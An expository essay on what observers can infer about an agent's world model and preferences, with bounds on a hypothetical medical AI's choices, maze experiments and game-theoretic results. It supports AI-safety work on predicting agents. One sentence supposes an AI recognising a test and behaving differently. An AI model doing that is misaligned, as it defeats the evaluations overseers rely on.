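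The *preference gap* between two actions is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second, calculated with the agent's world model for the new setting. If utility runs from 0 to 1, the gap lies between −1 and 1. The observer can't calculate the gap without knowing the agent's model, but can look for its lowest value across all models that fit the record. If that value is positive, the agent is certain to reject the second action.

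### The medical AI

An AI system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1, and its utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Patients are of five equally common kinds, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1. The hospital then starts giving everyone a second drug that fixes blood pressure at level 1. The table shows which treatments work before this change, and which would work after it according to two models the AI might have.

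| Kind of patient | Usual blood pressure | Works before | Works after, model A | Works after, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Only 1 | Only 1 | Only 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Only 1 | Neither | Only 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Only 0 | Only 1 | Only 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Only 1 | Only 0 |

Before the change, treatment 1 works for three of the five kinds of patient and treatment 0 works for two, so they score 0.6 and 0.4 and the AI gives treatment 1. Models A and B give the same outcomes in this setting. They also give the same outcomes after the change for patients of kinds 1 and 4, because the drug doesn't change their blood pressure. They differ on the other three kinds, whose response at level 1 nobody has seen. In model A, treatment 1 now scores 0.8 and treatment 0 scores 0.2, so the AI stays with treatment 1. In model B, treatment 1 scores 0.4 and treatment 0 scores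 0.8, so the AI switches to treatment 0.

We bound the gap by letting the three unseen kinds respond in any way. Treatment 1 works for kinds 1 and 4, so it scores at least 0.4, and it scores 1 if it also works for everybody else. Treatment 0 works for kind 4 and fails for kind 1, so it scores between 0.2 and 0.8. The gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Model B reaches the limit of −0.4. The gap in favour of treatment 0 is −0.6 in model A, and reaching −0.8 requires a third model in which treatment 1 also works for kind 2.

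The record narrows treatment 1's advantage over treatment 2 from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. This range includes both negative and positive values, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The limits don't show how probable each value between them is, so treatment 1 isn't the more likely choice just because most of the range favours it.

### When an observer can rule out an action

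Theorem 1 in Bellot and colleagues' paper gives the general rule for interventions. In the simplest case, each action either succeeds or fails and the agent has no other information about the case. If the intervention sets a variable to the value z, the observer can rule out action d* exactly when some other action d satisfies

P_d(z and success) + P_d*(z and failure) > 1.

Here P_d is the probability in the observed setting when the agent takes action d. For the medical AI, treatment 1 succeeds at level 1 for 40 per cent of all patients, and treatment 0 fails at level 1 for 20 per cent. These add up to 0.6, which is 0.4 less than 1, the same number as in the lower limit on the gap.

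If the actions don't affect the variable, neither probability can exceed the share of cases that already had the value z. The sum can therefore exceed 1 only if more than half of the observed cases had that value. Only 40 per cent of the patients had level 1, so no pattern of recoveries could have made the AI predictable. Suppose instead that 80 per cent had level 1, and that treatment 1 still worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half. The sum would be 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, and the observer could rule out treatment 0. The AI is thus much easier to predict under an intervention that makes a common condition universal than under one that makes a rare condition universal.

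The rule is exact because, whenever the inequality fails, some world model that fits the record gives the agent no reason to reject d*. If the agent also sees context, such as a symptom, the formula is longer because the intervention may change how many patients have that symptom.

If an agent has only two actions, an observer who can rule one out knows which the agent will choose. When there are more than two actions, Bellot and colleagues call the agent *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one and *strongly predictable* if only one remains. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous action.

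Theorem 2 covers agents that are grounded in several settings. Suppose a new clinic will fix both blood pressure and diet. In the AI's original hospital, 20 per cent of patients have both required values. The AI has also worked in a second hospital that fixes everyone's diet at the required value, where 70 per cent have the required blood pressure. Suppose also that treatment 1 works for all the patients with both values and treatment 0 works for half of them. Treatment 0 is ruled out if the share of patients with both values, plus the share who have both values and are helped only by treatment 1, exceeds 1. This sum is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 in the original hospital and 0.7 + 0.35 = 1.05 in the second, so the data from the second hospital rule out treatment 0. The theorem uses the tightest limit that any setting gives for each action, so adding a setting never loosens the limits.

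The paper presents this condition as exact too, but its proof of exactness covers only two settings. With three, the condition can be too cautious. Suppose that in the original hospital half the patients have only the required blood pressure and half have only the required diet. In a second hospital everyone has the diet and half have the blood pressure, and in a third everyone has the blood pressure and half have the diet. Fixing the diet changes nothing for patients who already followed it, so the second hospital shows how the other half respond to the combination. By the same reasoning, the third hospital shows how the remaining patients respond. An observer who combines the records therefore knows the effect on everyone. The theorem does not combine the two halves of the patients, so even if treatment 1 worked for everybody and treatment 0 for nobody, the theorem's sum would be only 0.5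 + 0.5 = 1, which is not enough to rule out treatment 0.

### When the change itself is unclear

An AI may know that blood pressure will be different in a new hospital without knowing how it will differ. By Theorem 3, the observer then cannot rule out any ranking of actions there, whatever the record contains.

Suppose the AI expects every patient's blood pressure to switch to the other level. It believes that after the switch, treatment 1 will stop working for the patients it works for now and won't start working for anyone else. It also believes that treatment 0 will keep working for the patients it works for now and start working for all the others. These beliefs fit the record perfectly, and they imply that after the switch treatment 0 will cure everyone and treatment 1 will cure no one. If we swap the treatments, the beliefs still fit the record but imply the opposite. The gap can therefore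 be anything from −1 to 1.

Some data from the new setting can help. In the paper's example, the AI moves to an older population in which 90 per cent of patients have blood pressure at level 1, compared with 40 per cent before. The AI and the observer both know these shares but not the reason for the change. Theorem 4 gives limits on the gap for patients at level 1, which we can derive from the table. If everyone were at level 1, treatment 1 would fail for at most 60 per cent of patients. It must therefore work for at least 30 of the 90 per cent now at that level, or one third of them. Treatment 0 works for at most 80 of the 90 per cent, or eight ninths. The gap in favour of treatment 1 is then at least 1/3 − 8/9, which is about −0.56.

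In the other direction, the theorem gives −1, which is no information. Bellot and colleagues note that these limits are not always the tightest possible, and here we can improve on them. Treatment 0 must work for at least one ninth of the patients at level 1, and treatment 1 can work for at most all of them, so the gap in favour of treatment 0 is at least −0.89. If the share at level 1 rose to 100 per cent, the limits would be −0.4 and −0.8, as for the second drug. If it stayed at 40 per cent, the data would not help, because the AI might believe that the patients now at level 1 are entirely different ones.

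### Weaker assumptions about the agent

Real systems may not have exactly correct beliefs or exactly the goal that the observer measures. The next table shows how the limits for the second drug change when the observer assumes less.

| What the observer assumes | Gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least | Gap in favour of treatment 0 is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs and the measured goal | −0.4 | −0.8 |
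| Beliefs within 0.1 of the observed frequencies | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| A goal that agrees with at least 90 per cent of measured recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| No known relation between the two goals | −1 | −1 |

The figures for approximately correct beliefs use total variation distance to measure the error. Bellot and colleagues estimated these figures by drawing random distributions near the observed one and keeping the lowest gap they found, but this missed the true minimum. The gap can be as low as −0.6 if the AI thinks that treatment 1 succeeds at level 1 for 30 per cent of all patients instead of 40, and that treatment 0 fails at that level for 10 per cent instead of 20. The other limit is similarly −0.9.

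An AI might also pursue its own notion of health, which usually agrees with the biomarker that the hospital measures. In the paper's example, at least 90 per cent of the patients whom the biomarker classes as healthy are also healthy by the AI's notion, but the observer assumes nothing about how the AI regards patients whom the biomarker classes as ill. This lowers the limit for treatment 1 from −0.4 to −0.64. Even with 100 per cent agreement about healthy patients, the limit would be −0.6, so most of the drop comes from not knowing how the AI regards the ill patients. An observer who knew this could narrow the range considerably.

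The agent may also fail to notice small differences in utility. If it reliably rejects an action only when another is better by more than some amount λ, the observer can rule out an action only when the lower limit on the gap exceeds λ, instead of zero. In the case where 80 per cent of patients already had level 1, the gap in favour of treatment 1 was at least 0.2. The observer could still rule out treatment 0 for an AI that notices differences of 0.1, but not for one that notices only differences above 0.3.

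Knowing something about the causal structure helps the observer predict the AI's choice. If the AI believes that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, it will expect patients whom the drug brings to level 1 to respond like patients who were already at that level. Treatment 1 then scores 1 and treatment 0 scores 0.5, so the observer can predict treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption, that blood pressure and recovery have no hidden common cause after adjusting for a measured variable, also gives tighter limits. The assumption has to be true of the AI's model, so an observer who learns that it is true of the patients must still check that the AI believes it.

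### What the observer is supposed to have seen

The observer in these theorems has much more data than a record of choices, because they know the result of every action, including those the agent usually avoids. The agent must therefore have tried each action at least sometimes. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes how an agent who learns only from her own choices can reach a steady state, in which her beliefs about causes fit the results of the action she considers best. If the medical AI always gave treatment 1 and saw 60 per cent of patients recover, nothing would correct a belief that treatment 0 works for only 20 per cent. The AI would not be grounded, but its choices would look the same as those of a grounded AI.

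This makes the negative results stronger, since an observer with less data can't do better. It also means that the AI's choices add nothing to the calculation, because grounding and the results of both treatments already imply that the AI gives treatment 1. The observer could have taken the same numbers from a randomised trial that involved no AI. The limits on what the AI believes about the second drug are the same as the limits on what anybody could infer about the drug from that trial. The observer could learn from a further trial with the second drug which treatment is better, but not which one the AI considers better, unless the AI learned from that trial too.

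The theorems also assume that the agent knows about the change. If nobody told the AI about the second drug and it saw a patient with blood pressure at level 1, it would choose as it does for any other patient at that level. Treatment 1 works for all the level 1 patients it has seen and treatment 0 works for half, so the observer could confidently predict treatment 1. Telling an agent about a change can therefore make the agent harder to predict, although it may also help the agent choose well.

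Bellot and colleagues list other limitations. They assume that the models have no feedback loops, that the observer knows the frequencies exactly, and that the agent doesn't follow rules that forbid an action whatever its utility. The limits also treat every model that fits the record alike. A doctor might think model B far-fetched, because in it the second drug reverses the effects of both treatments on patients of kind 2. An observer who assigns probabilities to models can make sharper predictions, as in work by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that the paper discusses. But as with the two Anas, the observer can't use the record to correct the relative probabilities of models that fit it equally well.

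### Running the agent in the new setting

An observer who can put the agent in the new setting may not need to infer anything. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) trained two AI agents to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze. One agent trained only in mazes where the type of floor matched the side the reward was on, while the other trained on every combination of floor and side. In mazes where floor and side matched, both turned left with probability 0.996 when the reward was on the left. The researchers then moved the reward independently of the floor. When the reward was on the left, the agent trained on every combination still turned left with probability 0.996, but the other did so with probability 0.536 because it had learned to follow the floor.

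In another maze, a cue at the start showed which way to turn at the end. One agent had an internal memory, and the other, which had none, kept to one side of the corridor as a reminder. Both nearly always turned the correct way when undisturbed. When the researchers pushed them to the opposite side of the corridor after the cue for left, the agent with a memory still turned left with probability 0.996, compared with 0.107 for the other agent.

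A few trials thus settled a question that no amount of observation in the original mazes could have. They don't show whether the agent that followed the floor had a false belief about where the reward was or had come to want something else, but an observer who only needs to predict its actions doesn't need to know which. The medical AI could be tested similarly by giving it simulated patients who take the second drug and seeing what it prescribes, provided that it doesn't recognise the test and behave differently. Economists who want to know how farmers would respond to a tax can rarely run such a test.

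Déletang and colleagues also consider what to do without a simulator. They watched an unknown agent take a red reward in a room whose door happened to be open, and asked which reward it would have taken if the door to another room had been open instead. Using a model of two other agents, one trained to collect red rewards and the other green, they estimated a 0.992 probability that it would have taken red. They had to assume that the unknown agent was like one of these two. They acknowledge that nobody can make meaningful claims of this kind without a suitable population for comparison.

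### Agents that do well after every change

An agent that copes with many changes reveals more about its world model. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents whose regret stays below δ after each local intervention, including interventions that hide information from the agent. For almost all decision problems that meet the theorem's conditions, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The model's error shrinks to zero as δ does, and the model is exact at zero regret.

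This doesn't conflict with the result for the medical AI, because the two results assume different data. The medical AI's observer has seen it in only one setting, whereas Richens and Everitt's observer knows the agent's policy under every intervention. That includes its policy when a drug holds blood pressure fixed, which is what the medical AI's observer wanted to find out. The theorem is more useful for explaining why an agent is so adaptable than for predicting what it will do in a hospital where it hasn't yet been used.

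*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends a related theorem about agents that can pursue any goal we give them. Suppose we want to know the probability that pressing a button turns on a light. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can step left and then see the light come on at most 300 times in 1,000 presses, or it can step right and then see it come on more than 300 times. A capable agent steps in the direction that is more likely to achieve the goal. We can vary the number 300 to find where the agent's first step changes direction, and use that number to estimate how often the light comes on.

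The earlier theorem required an agent that never randomises and sees the full state of its environment. Cifuentes removes both requirements. If the true probability is 0.3 and the agent always achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible chance of success, his formula for randomising agents gives an error of at most about 0.02 after 1,000 presses. The questions work like Clara's bets, but here the observer sets the goal, so the agent's beliefs can't be confused with an unknown utility.

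The method recovers how actions work in the environment where the agent is competent. For the medical AI, this would be the recovery rates of 60 and 40 per cent, which it knows if it is grounded. An observer could therefore use such questions to check whether an agent is grounded, but not to distinguish model A from model B.

### Preferences over interventions

Decision theorists have asked what an observer would need to know to recover the agent's causal model completely. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) start from an agent's ranking of interventions that set one variable or several, including conditional plans such as "if the interest rate is 5 per cent, borrow a million dollars, otherwise do nothing".

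They infer an agent's beliefs mainly from its indifference between interventions. Consider a patient of kind 3 who gets treatment 1 while the second drug holds their blood pressure at level 1. In model A this patient recovers, so an AI with model A is indifferent between this intervention and one that also makes the patient recover by some other means. An AI with model B would prefer the second intervention. In general, if an agent is indifferent between setting Y alone and also setting Z to some value, the observer can treat it as believing that setting Y already gives Z that value.

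Halpern and Piermont prove that an agent maximises expected utility according to some causal model exactly when its ranking satisfies five axioms. The first is a consistency condition that makes it possible to represent the ranking by adding up utilities across situations. The others concern causation:

- For each setting of the outside factors, the agent treats only one starting situation as possible.
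- Every intervention gives each other variable some definite value.
- Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else.
- Causes don't run in a circle.

The causal model is unique if and only if, for every intervention, exactly one value of each other variable passes the indifference test. This condition fails if the agent doesn't care about some variable. The medical AI cares only about recovery, so if blood pressure makes no difference to a patient's recovery, we can't tell from the AI's ranking what it believes about that patient's blood pressure. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions, because all the remaining models give the same ranking of interventions.

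By Halpern and Piermont's uniqueness result, an observer with the complete ranking could learn the causal rules the agent believes in, but not how likely it thinks each setting of the outside factors is. Because utility in their theorem may depend on those factors, we can rescale probabilities and utilities against each other without changing the ranking, as we did for Clara in the rainy model.

Nobody is likely to have the complete ranking. One of the interventions in the example makes the patient recover directly, which a hospital choosing between treatments cannot do. The comparison also applies only to patients of kind 3, whom nobody can identify. An observer could describe such choices to a person or a language model, but would then have to rely on the answers. Most importantly, the complete ranking includes the comparison between treatments 0 and 1 when blood pressure is fixed at level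 1, which is what the observer wants to predict. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining what it means for an agent to have a causal model, and for testing whether it behaves as if it had one, than for predicting what it will do in a new setting.

Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, infers an agent's causal beliefs from bets. The agent first chooses a policy that fixes some variables and then bets on the others. Suppose Alex bets on Mr Kane's earnings. Alex may bet differently after learning that Mr Kane chose to get a degree than after forcing him to get one, because choosing a degree is a sign of ability. Alex believes education causes earnings if changing Mr Kane's education, while the policy holds everything else fixed, changes how Alex bets on his earnings. If the bets satisfy certain axioms, they determine a unique diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects.

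It is easier to arrange bets on a patient's recovery than to make the patient recover, but the bets can't be settled until someone carries out the policy. Schenone also assumes that policies don't change what money is worth to the agent, which avoids the problem that made Clara's bets ambiguous. He concedes that his set-up may be hard to test on people in a laboratory. His decision maker is an analyst's statistical model, and he proposes the axioms as rules the model should satisfy.

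### Adding evidence about beliefs

Several papers from 2026 present methods for learning an agent's beliefs and preferences separately, in order to predict what it would do if its beliefs changed. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) argues that a system trained only to predict behaviour can't do this, however accurate it is. The paper fits a model that represents beliefs and desires explicitly to records of where agents go. The model can then be used to calculate where an agent would go if one of its beliefs were different, for example if it thought a place was closed.

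An observer can use an explicit model to calculate an answer, but that answer may not be the only one consistent with the agent's behaviour. A method of this kind could fit either model A or model B to the medical AI's record, and its prediction for the second drug would depend on which model its built-in assumptions led it to select. A range such as −0.4 to 0.8 at least shows the observer how much the predictions consistent with the record can differ.

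Asking the AI would provide new evidence. An answer that 80 per cent of patients would recover with treatment 0 after the change would fit model B and contradict model A. Bellot and colleagues leave such statements out because what a system says may not match what it does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests this match by using language models' answers to probability questions to predict held-out decisions. In less capable models, the relationship between beliefs and decisions was weak and noisy. Stronger models came progressively closer to acting whenever their implied probability passed some threshold. The researchers also predicted answers to questions that were reworded or on a different subject, and these predictions were significantly less accurate for less capable models. An observer therefore has more reason to rely on a strong language model's stated beliefs, though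 a match on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee a match after a change the model has never encountered.

Researchers can also look inside a system. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimates agents' beliefs from their internal activations and their reports, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer their preferences from behaviour. Finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it to decide, so the researchers also altered the hidden representations and the written reasoning to see how this affected the agents' choices. With the medical AI, an observer could alter whatever seems to represent the effect of blood pressure on treatment 0 and see whether the AI prescribes something else.

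## Moves that are never played in games

In a game, each player's best action depends on how the others would respond, unlike in the medical AI example, where patients did not choose their blood pressure based on what they expected the AI to prescribe. The response that determines a player's best action may never occur. For example, a threat that works is never carried out, so the record of play does not include the choice that explains the outcome.

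### A café that never opens

In an invented example, Greta is deciding whether to open a café on a street where Hugo already has one. If she does, Hugo can start a price war or share the customers with her. The table shows what each outcome is worth to Greta and to two possible versions of Hugo.

| Result | Greta | Tough Hugo | Soft Hugo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greta stays out | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| She opens and Hugo starts a price war | −1 | 2 | 0 |
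| She opens and Hugo shares the trade | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If Greta knows that Hugo is tough, she stays out, because a price war would cost her 1. She may also stay out if he is soft but she doesn't know it. If she gives a price war probability p, opening is worth 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p to her, which is negative when p is above two thirds. For example, she may think that 70 per cent of café owners are tough, although Hugo is soft. The observer sees an empty shop in both cases and can't tell how Hugo ranks a price war against sharing.

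Greta's choice to stay out doesn't reveal how worried she is either. She stays out whether p is 0.7 or 0.9, but if the landlord offers a discount worth 0.2 to her, she opens at 0.7 and still stays out at 0.9. If the discount is worth 2, she opens whatever she believes, and whether a price war follows depends on which Hugo she faces. An observer who has to forecast the price war faces the same problem as with the two Anas.

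A rail strike could have revealed by chance how Ana ranks the bus and the bicycle. Here, fear of Hugo's reply keeps his opponent from making the one move that would reveal his ranking, and the observer learns less as that fear grows.

Game theorists usually make up for the missing evidence by assuming something about how people reason. A *strategy* specifies a player's move at every point where they might have to make one. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. Soft Hugo's plan to start a price war meets this condition, because Greta stays out and he never has to carry it out. *Backward induction*, which works out the last move first, rules the plan out because soft Hugo wouldn't want to start the war if Greta did enter. An observer who knows Greta's payoffs, and assumes that she knows Hugo's and that both reason backwards, can conclude from the empty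 shop that Hugo is tough, but the empty shop is no evidence for those assumptions.

### Bets on events that never happen

*Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games* (Siniscalchi, 2022) explains why offering the players bets, as with Clara and the weather, fails to test such assumptions under the usual standard of *sequential rationality*. This standard requires a player's strategy to be optimal, given their beliefs, at each point the strategy allows them to reach.

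In his main example, retold here, Hugo invites Greta to run a market stall with him. If she declines, each of them gets 2. If she accepts, each picks Saturday or Sunday without knowing the other's choice, and they earn nothing unless they pick the same day. Saturday is worth 3 to Greta and 1 to Hugo, and Sunday is worth 1 to Greta and 3 to Hugo. In one equilibrium, Greta declines because both of them would pick Sunday if she accepted.

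Suppose the experimenter wants to check that Hugo would expect Greta to pick Sunday if she accepted. Greta never accepts, so the experimenter can't wait until she does and then offer Hugo bets on the day. Asking him beforehand for the probability that Greta accepts and picks Sunday doesn't help either. His answer is zero, and so is his probability that she accepts, so the experimenter can't divide one by the other to find what he would believe if she accepted.

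Greta's belief about Hugo is hard to measure for a different reason. She knows she will decline, so nobody will settle a bet on Hugo's choice of day, and she loses nothing by betting foolishly.

Forcing Greta to accept would change what the experimenter is trying to measure. If Greta gives up a guaranteed 2 to run the stall, Hugo may infer that she is hoping for 3 and pick Saturday. If she could not decline, he can infer nothing from her taking part, and he may well pick Sunday. Siniscalchi notes that the same problem arises if the experimenter overrides Greta's refusal only occasionally.

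### Siniscalchi's remedy

Siniscalchi proposes a slightly stricter standard, *structural rationality*. A player's strategy must be optimal from the start of the game under beliefs that give some positive probability to every point where the player might have to move. It must be possible to choose these beliefs arbitrarily close to the player's actual ones, including those the player would hold on reaching each of those points.

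Hugo can choose either a prize worth 1 if Greta accepts and picks Sunday, or a payment worth 0.5 if she accepts and picks either day. If he is certain that she will decline, both are worth nothing and he may take either. If he thinks she has a one in a million chance of accepting, and would then pick Sunday with probability 0.9, the prize is worth 0.9 millionths and the payment 0.5 millionths, so he takes the prize. He would do the same for any smaller chance above zero.

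Siniscalchi combines such bets with a version of the *strategy method*, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967. In Selten's method, players commit in advance to an answer for every contingency, whereas in Siniscalchi's version they only announce their answers.

1. Each player privately reports a strategy and chooses a bet on what the others have reported.
2. The experimenter picks one player at random. That player plays the game for real against the experimenter, who carries out the strategies the others reported.
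3. The selected player receives one of three rewards, with equal chances: the payoff from the game, the payoff from the bet, or a small bonus for having played as reported. The other players get a fixed sum.

The experimenter can now settle Greta's bet on Hugo's choice of day even if she declines, because Hugo has reported a day. He has reason to report it truthfully, because he sees some chance, however small, that Greta will report that she accepts, and he would then lose the bonus if he chose a different day from the one he reported. He also can't use the report as a threat, because Greta doesn't see it before she decides. Siniscalchi proves that structurally rational players choose the same strategies as in the original game, and that their bets reveal whether they think an event's probability is above or below a stated value.

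Sequential rationality is not enough for this result. A sequentially rational Hugo who is certain that Greta will decline may take the payment of 0.5 even if he is equally certain that she would otherwise have picked Sunday. The two standards allow the same strategies for almost all payoffs and differ only in how they treat ties, but a bet on something the player considers impossible always creates a tie.

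If Hugo is nearly sure that Greta will decline, his only incentive to bet carefully is a difference of less than a millionth of a prize, and a critic can deny that people care about differences that small. Siniscalchi also assumes that players have the same beliefs about each other's reports as they would about each other's moves in the original game. That may be false if people calmly announce that they would share the street but lose their temper when the rival café opens.

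The method can also mislead if Hugo's reason for starting a price war is to punish Greta. When the experimenter selects Hugo, Greta gets her fixed sum whatever he does, so he can't hurt her and may report that he would share. The theory avoids this by assuming that a player's payoff depends only on the moves in the game. Hugo's bets, like Clara's, could mislead if a prize were worth more to him on one day than on the other. The method also needs an experimenter, so it can't be applied to a street where the shop has already stood empty for ten years.

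### Whether choices can define payoffs

The tables above give payoffs as if somebody had already measured them. Ken Binmore, who defines preference by choice, thinks the numbers record what players would choose. Lehtinen (2011) disagrees with him in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, arguing that a player's choices in a game can't define that game's payoffs.

They disagree about the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. Binmore first asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve was going to cooperate. If Adam would defect, Binmore assigns him a payoff of 4 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. Binmore then asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve was going to defect. If Adam would defect again, Binmore assigns him 2 for defecting and 1 for cooperating.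 It is then a tautology that a consistent Adam defects.

Lehtinen replies that Adam faces neither of these choices in the game, because he doesn't know what Eve will do. If she cooperates with probability p, defecting is worth 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2p + 2 to him and cooperating is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so Lehtinen agrees that a rational Adam defects. But this follows from Adam's payoffs and the assumption that he maximises expected payoff, and the payoffs were not inferred from his choice in the game.

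Each player chooses only a strategy, and the outcome also depends on the other players' strategies. Greta stays out although she would rather share the street, so an observer who read her choice as a ranking of those two outcomes would get the ranking backwards. As with the two friends and the lake, nobody could offer a player a choice between some pairs of outcomes, even outside the game. In an example Lehtinen borrows from Hausman, Darcy can choose whether to propose to Elizabeth, but not whether she accepts.

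Binmore's position is stronger if payoffs describe what players would choose in separate, one-person decisions, and Lehtinen accepts payoffs of that kind. But he argues that finding out what those choices are takes psychological knowledge that the choice view was supposed to make unnecessary. If an experimenter asks Hugo in a laboratory whether he prefers a price war or a quiet life, the question leaves out that Greta has just moved onto his street, and the experimenter has to know whether that matters to him. Lehtinen seems right that play alone doesn't supply the payoffs, though Binmore can still use the word "payoff" for the hypothetical choices.

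### When any behaviour fits

Lehtinen quotes Binmore's warning that any behaviour in a finite game where players see all earlier moves is consistent with backward induction if the theorist may choose the payoffs afterwards. In *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable*, Bossert and Sprumont (2013) prove a related result for an observer who sees what a group chooses from every menu but doesn't know who the players are, their preferences or the order in which they move.

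Suppose a family picks the coast over the lake, the coast over the mountains, and the lake over the mountains, but goes to the mountains when all three are available. No single ranking fits these choices, because the family rejects the mountains when the only alternative is the coast or the lake. The following game produces these choices. It is Bossert and Sprumont's game with a family added.

| Player | Decision | Relevant ranking |
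|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | Lets the uncle or the mother decide | Coast, mountains, lake |
| Uncle | Coast or lake | Lake, coast |
| Mother | Lets the son or the daughter decide | Lake, mountains, coast |
| Son | Coast or lake | Coast, lake |
| Daughter | Coast or mountains | Mountains, coast |

With all three places available, the uncle would pick the lake, the son the coast and the daughter the mountains. The mother prefers the mountains to the coast, so she would let the daughter decide. The grandmother prefers the mountains to the lake, so she lets the mother decide, and the family goes to the mountains. If the lake is closed, the uncle has to pick the coast, which is the grandmother's favourite, so she lets him decide.

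Bossert and Sprumont prove that some game of this kind exists for every possible pattern of choices. *Every choice correspondence is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Rehbeck, 2014) extends the result to groups that may pick several options from a menu and players who may be indifferent. *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Li and Tang, 2017) extends it to random choices. The hypothesis that a group reasons backwards therefore rules out no pattern of choices unless the observer knows or assumes something more about the game. Without that, an observer can't infer anything about what the daughter wants from the family's holidays.

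The hypothesis becomes testable again if the observer knows the order of moves and who makes them. Bossert and Sprumont cite work by Indrajit Ray and Lin Zhou, who give conditions that choices must then satisfy if the observer also sees play with various moves removed. On Hugo's street, the observer would need to see what happens when Greta cannot stay out. That would reveal Hugo's ranking, provided that removing the option doesn't change how the players reason, as it does in the market-stall example.

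### Predicting how firms will respond to each other

Economists who study competing firms usually assume, as in models of a single agent, that each firm takes each available action some of the time, so every situation in the model eventually occurs. Their predictions about a new policy can still fail, because nobody has seen how the firms would respond to each other under it.

When a known sum is added to a single agent's costs, we can always still predict its behaviour, as Emil's move to the city showed. *On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2017) shows that we may not be able to when two firms compete. In the first model, a firm earns 1.2 in each period when it is alone in the market and loses 1.2 when its rival is there too. Entering costs 0.2, and a firm that leaves receives 0.1. In the second model, every payoff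 is zero unless both firms are active. The researchers chose the remaining payoffs so that both models imply the same behaviour. They then raised the cost of entry by 0.25. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that a firm is active in the next period.

| Who is active now | Before | Rival's behaviour fixed, both models | Both firms adjust, first model | Both firms adjust, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
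| Neither firm | 57.6 | 52.7 | 63.4 | 51.6 |
| Only the rival | 30.5 | 25.7 | 20.7 | 24.3 |
| Only this firm | 84.2 | 87.5 | 98.3 | 83.6 |
| Both firms | 59.5 | 64.3 | 69.2 | 61.2 |

The two models make the same predictions as long as the rival behaves as before. Once both firms adjust, the predictions differ even on whether a higher entry cost makes firms more or less likely to enter an empty market. In the first model, more firms enter because being alone is valuable and the higher cost keeps rivals away later. In the second, being alone is worth nothing, so fewer firms enter. When the rival changes its behaviour, the firm faces different odds of each future state, as Emil did when the coach company changed its route.

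Kalouptsidi and colleagues conjecture that all practically relevant predictions about dynamic games have this problem. One worked example can't establish that, but it does show that a result for single agents doesn't automatically carry over to games.

More varied data could identify the payoffs. Suppose a rival is in the market half the time. A firm that gains 2 when the rival is out and loses 2 when the rival is in averages 0, the same as a firm whose payoff is always 0. If the rival is in the market 60 per cent of the time instead, the first firm's average falls to −0.4 and the second's stays at 0. Liu and Lin (2026) prove in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* that if nothing restricts how payoffs depend on the rival, the observer needs enough variation in rivals' behaviour. Changes in how actions affect future states can't replace this variation. With two states and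 two actions for the rival, the observer has to see the rival follow at least three different policies.

Small variations are enough to identify payoffs in principle, but Liu and Lin point out that identifying them is not the same as measuring them. If the rival's share rises only to 50.1 per cent, the first firm's average falls by 0.004. A tenth of the variation requires about a hundred times as much data, and far more if payoffs depend on what two rivals do jointly. Liu and Lin studied 241 American air routes on which both American and Southwest appear. Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of the quarterly observations, which left little variation to learn from. Even the best-measured effect of Southwest's presence on American's payoffs had a margin of uncertainty about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour.

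### Bounds on what firms would do

An economist who can't identify the payoffs can report every prediction that fits the data. In *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, Kline and Tamer (2024) start from the identified set of payoffs and, for each member of the set, collect the predictions from all the equilibria of the game under the new policy. There may be several equilibria even when the payoffs are known. For example, if a route is profitable for one airline but not for two, either airline could end up flying it.

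Li (2026), in *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions*, skips the separate step of estimating payoffs. He adds a description of the new situation to the model of the old one and finds which values of the quantity of interest are consistent with both. The method also covers profits, which are hard to bound because the data may limit them on only one side. For example, a firm's decision to enter a market shows that it expected to make at least as much as it would by staying out, but not how much more.

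Sometimes the observer can predict play without considering payoffs. Canen and Song (2026), in *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models*, study policies that change something all the players can see, such as a tax or a law. If some markets already operate under the new conditions, the observer can use behaviour there to predict behaviour elsewhere, provided the markets don't differ in relevant ways the observer can't see. This works only for games played once, and only if the policy leaves the players and their available actions unchanged. If the game has several equilibria and the policy doesn't alter them, the players must also keep selecting among them as before, which the old data can't confirm.

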